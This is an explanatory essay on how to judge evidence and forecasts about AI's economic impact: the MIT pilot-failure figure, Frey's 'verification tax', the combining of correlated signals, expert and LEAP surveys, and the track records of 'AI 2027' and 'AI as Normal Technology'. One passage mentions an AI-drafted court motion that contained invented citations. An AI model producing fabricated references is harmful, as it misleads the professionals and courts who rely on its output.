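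Executives can easily talk positively about AI on an earnings call, and doing so can raise the share price, so the researchers also looked at spending. Aakash Kalyani, one of the economists who did the study, told Lichtenberg, "We trust what people do, not what they say." He found that firms that talk positively about AI have also increased their investment and research, a link his team did not find when it first looked in 2024. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026), a separate study for the San Francisco Fed, found that all of the growth in capital and research spending at listed firms came from the largest companies that are positive about AI.

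This spending shows that those companies believe what they say, but they could still be wrong. Many of them build AI infrastructure, so they are betting that other firms will find AI useful. Evidence that AI is already useful would have to come from the firms that buy it. For example, a hospital group that told investors AI had cut its billing costs, and then lowered its cost forecast for the next year, would be taking a risk based on its own experience with AI.

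Serdar Ozkan, another of the researchers, suggests that real gains may be invisible because AI makes whatever it produces cheaper. Suppose a studio used to sell 10 advertisements a month for $1,000 each, and with AI it sells 20 for $500 each. Its revenue is still $10,000, so its executives have no gain to report. But statisticians adjust output for prices, so if they notice the price has halved, they will record that output has doubled. Ozkan's argument therefore explains the lack of reported gains on earnings calls better than it explains weak national statistics, unless the price indices miss the change.

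### The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail

In August 2025, news stories reported that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that describes its findings as preliminary. Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune (2025) gave different numbers for the research, describing 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees.

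None of the three samples is random. People who attend industry conferences may be keener on AI than most managers, and companies choose which projects to make public. The samples are also small for such a precise claim. If the figure came from the 52 organisations, 5 percent would be two or three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 1 to 16 percent.

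The definition of success was also demanding. RCPmag's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) quotes the report as saying that 5 percent of integrated pilots "are extracting millions in value", while most have had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot could save a company's accountants 3,000 hours a year and still count among the other 95 percent, if the accountants spent those hours on checks they previously had no time for and the company's costs and revenue stayed the same.

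The total behind the percentage is unclear as well. RCPmag applies the 95 percent to businesses, its headline speaks of investments, and other accounts refer to pilots. According to a summary of the report, Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60 percent of organisations had evaluated AI systems built for business use, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had one in production. If this is the same 5 percent, most of the supposed failures never happened:

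| Out of 100 organisations | Number |
|---|---|
| Never evaluated a system | 40 |
| Evaluated one but ran no pilot | 40 |
| Ran a pilot that did not reach production | 15 |
| Put a system into production | 5 |

On these numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the system. We cannot tell whether that is low without knowing what share of ordinary software projects, the natural comparison, succeed within a few months.

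The figure also leaves out much of the AI that people were using. Fortune (2025) reported in another article that the 95 percent covers only formal investments. Staff at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while 40 percent of companies had official subscriptions.

Most companies in 2025 could not yet see an effect of AI on their profits, but the surveys that show this don't support the claim that 95 percent of pilots fail. In an Atlanta Fed survey cited by SIEPR, 80 percent of executives said that AI had yet to change their headcount or improve productivity, and most AI users in McKinsey's 2025 survey saw no effect on earnings. We would expect these results if AI's gains were delayed, as the J-curve predicts, but also if the technology were disappointing.

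### "Something Big Is Happening" and Frey's reply

In early 2026 Matt Shumer, who founded an AI startup, published the widely read essay "Something Big Is Happening". The economist Carl Benedikt Frey replied in May with *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). He treats the essay as typical of the AI industry's growing confidence that its technology will bring the next great productivity boom.

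The title's claim can't be proven wrong, because "something big" has no measure and no date. A founder of an AI company also gains if people believe it. He may have staked his career on it too, which is some evidence that he is sincere, but people who start AI companies usually expect a lot from AI already, so his sincerity is weak evidence that the claim is true. An essay like this is most useful as a report of what AI can do in its author's own work. To make a testable claim about the economy, it would need a number and a date, such as output per hour growing by at least 4 percent a year for three years before 2032.

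Frey notes that US output per hour grew at an annualised 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but only 0.2 percent over the year after adjusting for how hard firms were working their staff and machines. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because one figure covers a quarter and the other a year. Frey also describes the adjusted figure as labour productivity, but the San Francisco Fed makes that adjustment to total factor productivity, which tends to grow more slowly anyway. His figures end in 2025, so they are fair evidence against a boom by then, but little evidence about what newer models will do.

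Frey's main argument is about checking. Spreadsheets do not invent arithmetic, but AI can be wrong in ways that look right, so someone with expertise has to verify its work. He calls this the "verification tax":

net time saved = time saved on producing a draft − time spent making sure it is right.

If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a motion and four to check one written by AI, she saves six. If checking means finding every case again and reconstructing the argument, it might take nine hours, and she saves one. If it takes twelve, writing the motion herself would have been faster. Frey concludes that AI will help most where errors do little harm and are easy to spot, and adds that firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually run out of people who can check AI's work.

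He illustrates this with the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion that contained invented citations. The opposing lawyers, rather than the firm's own reviewers, found them. This shows that the problem can occur even at a prestigious firm, but one motion isn't enough to estimate an error rate. To estimate the size of the tax, a researcher would need to know how many motions lawyers draft with AI, how many of those contain serious errors, and how often motions written without AI contain them.

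The tax could also fall if AI becomes reliable enough for firms to check its work less often. Frey expects this to happen slowly, because courts, insurers and professional bodies have to agree on standards first. Several years of productivity growth above the computer boom's 3 percent, caused mainly by AI, would disprove his forecast that AI will not match the computer era.

### Dismissing progress that is real

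People can be too slow to believe a claim as well as too quick. One reason they are slow is that a tool everyone uses stops looking like progress. Kalyani gave Lichtenberg the example of digital maps, which briefly helped to make a New York taxi licence one of the most valuable assets in the city, until Uber disrupted the taxi business within a few years. By then a map on a phone was unremarkable. To correct for this, we can ask what people would have said about today's tool before it existed, preferably by finding what they wrote at the time.

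Early failures also leave a lasting impression. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his university exams and marked it a D. He then bet that no AI would be able to get As on his exams regularly before 2029. That March, a newer model, GPT-4, got an A on a new exam. Caplan was certainly sincere, since he had bet on his opinion, and he had tested the system himself. His mistake was to generalize from one model to AI as a whole.

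Frey makes a milder version of the same error in his reply. As evidence that checking can cancel out AI's benefits, he cites METR's trial from early 2025, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. By the time he wrote, METR's follow-up pointed to a speed-up, though an uncertain one. The earlier result is still good evidence about early-2025 tools. Claims about AI's limits, like claims about its successes, therefore need a date and the name of the model.

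The third reason is that people change the standard for "real" progress. Someone might say that AI will matter when it passes professional exams, then that exams are artificial and it must complete paid work, and then that isolated freelance projects are not a real job. Each new standard may be an improvement, since exam scores proved a poor guide to usefulness. But a person who changes the standard each time AI meets it can never be proved wrong. The old claim should therefore be judged first, as it was originally worded. In October 2025, "AI agents fail at nearly all paid freelance projects" was an accurate summary of the Remote Labor Index. Thirteen months later the best agent succeeded on about two in five, and anyone who had expected the failures to continue should admit they were wrong before pointing out what the index omits.

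Optimists also change the standard by which a prediction is judged. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed, and a country that had followed his advice about jobs would now be short of radiologists. A defender could set that advice aside and reply that he was right about how well AI would read scans.

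## Combining the signs into a forecast

An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only if each sign adds information that the others do not. Suppose she gives transformation a 20 percent chance and ordinary technology 80 percent. She then learns that data-centre spending, AI share prices and electricity use have all risen sharply, and thinks each rise was twice as likely under transformation as under ordinary technology. If the three signs are independent, she doubles her odds of one to four once for each sign, which brings them to two to one and raises her forecast to 67 percent.

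But one investment boom could have produced all three signs. Enthusiastic investors push up companies' share prices and fund new data centres, which use electricity. Suppose a boom is 80 percent likely if AI is transforming the economy and 40 percent likely if it is an ordinary technology, and that a boom always brings all three signs. The analyst has then learned only that there is a boom, which has a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds rise to one to two, and her forecast to 33 percent.

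Most real signs overlap only in part. The general rule is

odds after three signs = odds before × ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2, given sign 1 × ratio for sign 3, given signs 1 and 2.

If share prices and electricity use each have a ratio of 1.2 once she knows about the data centres, her forecast is 42 percent. She can estimate the ratio for electricity use, for example, by asking how likely the electricity figure was under each hypothesis, given the spending figures.

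### Grouping signs by cause

With dozens of signs, it is easier to group those that share a cause and estimate one ratio for each group. One possible grouping is:

| Group | Signs that tend to move together | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Data-centre construction, memory prices, AI share prices, electricity generation | Investors' willingness to fund AI |
| Ability | Exam scores, time horizons, success on freelance projects | The latest AI models |
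| Use | Firms using AI, hours of use, spending per employee | Employers' decisions to adopt AI |
| Output | GDP growth, output per hour, TFP | The same official data on output |
| Jobs | Employment of young workers, job advertisements, layoffs | The state of the labour market |

Suppose the analyst gives four groups of signs ratios of 1.2, 2, 0.8 and 0.7. Their product is about 1.3, which raises her forecast from 20 percent to 25 percent. If she had left out the two groups that count against transformation, her forecast would have risen to 38 percent. She should also include signs that fail to appear, but their absences can share a cause. For example, the Stanford tracker's neutral readings for output growth, labour productivity and TFP come largely from the same data, so she should not count them as three separate failures.

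The groups are not fully independent either, because a large enough boom affects output and jobs as well as spending. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists expect growth to continue, but think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next recession. Technology companies make up a third to a half of the S&P 500's value, depending on the definition, so a collapse could pull down share prices, construction, GDP and hiring within a few months. Those four declines would mostly reflect a single pullback by investors, even though they would look like separate pieces of evidence against transformation.

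### Averaging other people's forecasts

Shared causes also limit what an analyst can learn by asking many people. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, Weitz (2026) compares GDP forecasts from companies' finance chiefs with those of professional forecasters. The finance chiefs disagree three times as much as the professionals, yet their consensus is about as accurate because their individual errors cancel out.

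Errors that people share do not cancel. If each of *n* forecasts has a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ).

Suppose 100 people forecast growth, each with a typical error of 2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average forecast has a typical error of 0.2 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, the average has a typical error of 1 point, and asking a thousand more people would hardly reduce it. Errors in AI forecasts are probably highly correlated, since forecasters follow the same model releases and read one another's work.

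### Recording and scoring forecasts

A forecast is useful as a record if it includes a probability, a date, a source that will settle the question, and the group of signs it belongs to. The usual way to score it is the *Brier score*:

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose the correct probability in many similar cases is 33 percent. An analyst who says 33 percent will average about 0.22, while one who counts the same evidence three times and says 67 percent will average 0.33.

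For comparison, *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives October 2025 scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then.

Nobody can score a forecast of transformation for years, so analysts have to score questions that resolve sooner and hope that skill carries over. Those questions should cover several topics, because someone who answers twenty questions about data-centre spending could get nearly all of them right from one correct guess about the boom.

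Forecasters can also record their forecasts as bets, which makes carelessness expensive. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent in one year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20 percent chance. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession would not count. If output per person fell 10 percent and then rose 15 percent, it would be only 3.5 percent above its peak. The odds on such a bet are a rough guide to people's beliefs, because someone who expects to be rich after a transformation has less use for the winnings.

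### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected the most detailed forecasts of AI's economic effects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the US public. Participants took eight hours on average and gave reasons for their answers.

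The survey described three ways AI could develop by the end of 2030:

- *Slow.* AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- *Moderate.* AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- *Rapid.* AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory.

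These scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

The table shows each group's average probability for rapid progress and its median forecasts for around 2050. It combines company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". *Labour force participation* is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, currently about 62 percent.

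| Group | People | Chance of rapid progress | Annual growth, all things considered | Annual growth if progress is rapid | Participation if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 401 | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The median forecast in every group was for growth of about 2.5 percent a year to 2030, compared with about 2 percent in typical official and private forecasts. Karger and colleagues report that, under rapid progress, the experts forecast around 4 percent growth and 55 percent labour force participation for 2050. They attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They get that figure by applying the difference between the economists' forecasts for rapid and slow progress (55.0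 and 59.2 percent) to about 270 million adults. An ageing population explains much of the rest of the fall.

Growth of 4 percent would be a large change but well short of a transformation; the United States averaged about that between 1951 and 1973. Economists expect TFP growth of 2.5 percent a year around 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 1 percent recently. The definition of transformative AI that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use requires TFP growth of at least three times the historical average. The median economist therefore thinks AI could surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and still not be transformative, by that definition, twenty years later.

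Their reasons include slow adoption, shortages of chips and energy, trade wars and an ageing population. Some economists added that no advanced economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. They were far from certain, though. The median economist gave a one in ten chance that growth under rapid progress would be at least 7 percent around 2050, and the same chance that it would be 1 percent or less.

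The survey has weaknesses. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but the final results include only 121. They had hoped for about 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, and got two. The survey also displayed past data prominently, which the researchers acknowledge may have drawn forecasts towards historical trends.

### What the experts disagree about

Two people can make different forecasts because they disagree about AI or because they disagree about the economy. In the invented example below, everyone expects 2 percent growth unless AI progress is rapid:

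| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Ben | 50% | 6% | 4.0% |
| Carla | 40% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Dev | 40% | 7% | 4.0% |

If rapid AI progress arrives, Ana and Ben will both forecast 6 percent, because they disagree only about AI. Carla and Dev disagree only about the economy, and the same news would widen the gap between their forecasts from 1.6 percentage points to 4.

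A *variance decomposition* shows which kind of disagreement is more common. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and divided the total spread into four parts. For economists, the results were:

| Source of the spread | Growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy, for a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
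| Disagreement about the economy, for a given pace of AI progress | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. About 98 percent of the part that comes from disagreement concerns what AI would do to the economy. Economists are mostly like Carla and Dev, so better test scores alone will not settle their dispute.

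The economists' median forecasts show why beliefs about AI matter so little here. The economists expect growth to 2030 to be 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow, 2.6 percent if it is moderate and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Weighted by the average probabilities they give these scenarios, the forecasts average about 2.5 percent. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28 percent would raise that average only to 2.6 percent.

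The decomposition probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is coming as disagreement about the economy. The effect is probably small, since the two forecasts differ by only 0.6 points. A more serious problem is that "rapid" has no upper limit. If one person imagines AI that barely meets the description and another imagines something far beyond it, the method would again attribute the difference to economics. The written answers suggest that most people had similar scenarios in mind, but the survey may have missed those with the most extreme expectations.

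This may help explain why Cunningham, in a 2025 analysis that the paper disputes, concluded the opposite: "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He could be right about the gap between the most optimistic people at AI companies and typical economists, even if economists disagree with each other mainly about economics.

To settle a dispute like Carla and Dev's, an analyst needs evidence from places where AI is already capable. Radiology departments and call centres can now provide evidence on whether lower costs lead to more work or fewer jobs. Data on whether early adopters outperform their competitors would also help.

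### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, is a three-year project by the Forecasting Research Institute that surveys the same panel every month. Unlike a one-off survey, it can show how people respond to news. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

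LEAP's organisers sometimes use one month's answers to write the next month's questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, they asked panellists to list AI's mental limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a question that could be settled later.

*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the latest economic forecasts, based on a survey in June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing 5 percent a year in 2050, up from about 2 percent over the past two decades. Emerging and developing economies would grow close to 6 percent, not much faster than the 4.4 percent of 2025. Some panellists thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing off the route poorer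 countries have used to develop. The median expert also gave a one in ten chance of growth in advanced economies reaching at least 10 percent.

Panellists have become more confident that AI will matter a great deal. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) repeated a question from nine months earlier about how AI would rank among past technologies by 2040. Experts still thought AI would most likely rank with electricity, at 35 percent, but they gave another 35 percent in total to two higher levels, illustrated by agriculture and the rise of humans.

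The panel's experts give AI a one in three chance of mattering as much as agriculture did, which is hard to reconcile with the one in ten chance they give explosive growth in the rapid scenario. They may think that AI could change society profoundly without raising measured growth much, or they may not have compared their two answers. An analyst who takes a probability of transformation from this panel would get a much higher number from the question about importance than from the one about growth.

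### How accurate forecasters have been

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

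Later forecasts erred in the same direction:

- *Programming.* In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.
- *Long tasks.* In spring 2026, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had even closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. By September, Naam's extrapolation put the figure at 26.7 hours.
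- *Mathematics.* In summer 2025, experts gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, according to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was open until November 2026, when mathematicians and AI proved it.

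The programming result is less precise than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the announcement pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The mathematics forecast was not necessarily bad, because an event with a 20 percent chance still happens one time in five.

The repeated errors together are stronger evidence than any single error, but they are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in AI models caused them all. An analyst should therefore raise her forecasts of AI's abilities a good deal, but not count each error as independent evidence. She also has no strong reason to trust experts more than superforecasters, or the reverse.

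These errors are much weaker evidence about growth. When LEAP asked the same questions in February 2026, its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the survey by Karger and colleagues, but the growth forecasts were nearly the same. If AI's abilities keep exceeding expectations while the economy grows as expected, forecasters may have overestimated how much a given level of ability raises growth.

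Forecasters have hardly any record yet on adoption, jobs or growth, because most of those questions fall due in 2030 or later. The share of working hours in which people use generative AI allows a rough early check. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected 10.1 percent by 2030, and Bazir gives LEAP's forecast as 18 percent. The share was 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At its pace since 2024, it would reach about 12 percent by the end of 2030, or only about 8 percent if August's lower figure is a better guide. The economists' forecast is in between, while LEAP's would need use to grow at least twice as fast as it has so far. (The forecasts may not use exactly the same measure as the surveys.)

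In late 2025, 7 percent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies had a year of experience or less, down from 15 percent in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert expected the share to stay near 7 percent in 2026, and even in 2040. The 2026 forecast can be checked soon. A further fall in the share would suggest that experts had underestimated the pressure on beginners, although interest rates or offshoring could also have caused it.

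### How "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" have fared

The two best-known accounts of AI's future both date from April 2025. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose models speed up its research. By the end of 2026, its latest model can double the pace at which the company improves its methods, and in early 2027 the next one can triple it. A model that programs better than any person follows in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives later that year. *AI 2027* presented this as a plausible path, not a certainty, and its authors later agreed that AI this capable would probably not arrive before 2029.

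*AI as Normal Technology* makes fewer predictions with dates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, mainly because organisations change slowly. They also make a prediction about AI's abilities that is easier to test. They do not think AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, because so much of what decides them is unpredictable.

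| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: AI doubles the pace of research at the leading company by the end of 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to this, but very uncertain |
| *AI 2027*: the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil in late 2026 | Employment of young programmers has fallen a lot, though the fall began before the scenario appeared |
| *AI 2027*: the stock market rises 30 percent in 2026 | Looks out of reach after the autumn's fall in AI shares |
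| *AI as Normal Technology*: AI takes decades to spread | A quarter of US firms use it, about seven points more than a year ago |
| *AI as Normal Technology*: AI does not clearly beat trained people at forecasting | The best bots are now level with professionals |

METR's estimate is the most interesting of these. If Anthropic's progress doubled in speed and AI accounted for 80 percent of the speed-up, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But METR's range was wide enough that the company could be well behind the scenario or ahead of it. The scenario's next step, a model that beats every human programmer, is due in March 2027. That looks demanding, because OpenAI's agents recently completed only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for running its finished models.

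AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In spring 2026, the best bot in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. By September, AI systems held the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). But in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson found that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots were statistically tied. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, though a clear win for the bots on political questions next year would refute it.

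Evidence on adoption barely helps distinguish the two accounts. *AI 2027* has the decisive changes happen inside AI companies first, so it also implies a modest effect on the wider economy in 2026. The likelihood ratio for slow adoption is therefore close to 1 until at least 2027.

### What would change their minds

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In their joint essay for Asterisk, they wrote that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagree mainly about whether such AI will arrive soon.

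A personal assistant that works out of the box by the end of 2026 would count against Narayanan's view, and so would AI that improves itself. The 2026 deadline is near, and the two sides still have not agreed on a test for such an assistant.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has made a testable forecast that AI will start to improve itself within ten years. If AI companies automate nearly all of their research and progress speeds up only modestly, the argument for rapid transformation will have failed at its most important step. If companies still cannot automate that research by the mid-2030s, the forecast's timing will have been wrong, but AI could still start to improve itself later.

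A single observation is unlikely to end the dispute. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 sceptics. They spent eight weeks looking for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would bring their forecasts closer. Answering one of the best questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects were not among the strong candidates, although they would matter more in a dispute about growth. The organisers assumed that the answers would be correlated but had not asked by how much, so they could not predict how much several answers together would change anyone's forecast.

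Both sides could avoid that problem by forecasting combinations of events. For instance, each could state now how fast it expects AI research to go once AI does 90 percent of the work. The bottleneck formula limits the pace to ten times today's, even if AI did its part instantly. The AI Futures Project might expect a pace near that limit, while Narayanan and Kapoor might expect a much slower one because experiments would still take time. Each side could also forecast growth in the wider economy five years later. The two sets of forecasts would show whether they disagree about AI, like Ana and Ben, or about the economy, like Carla and Dev.
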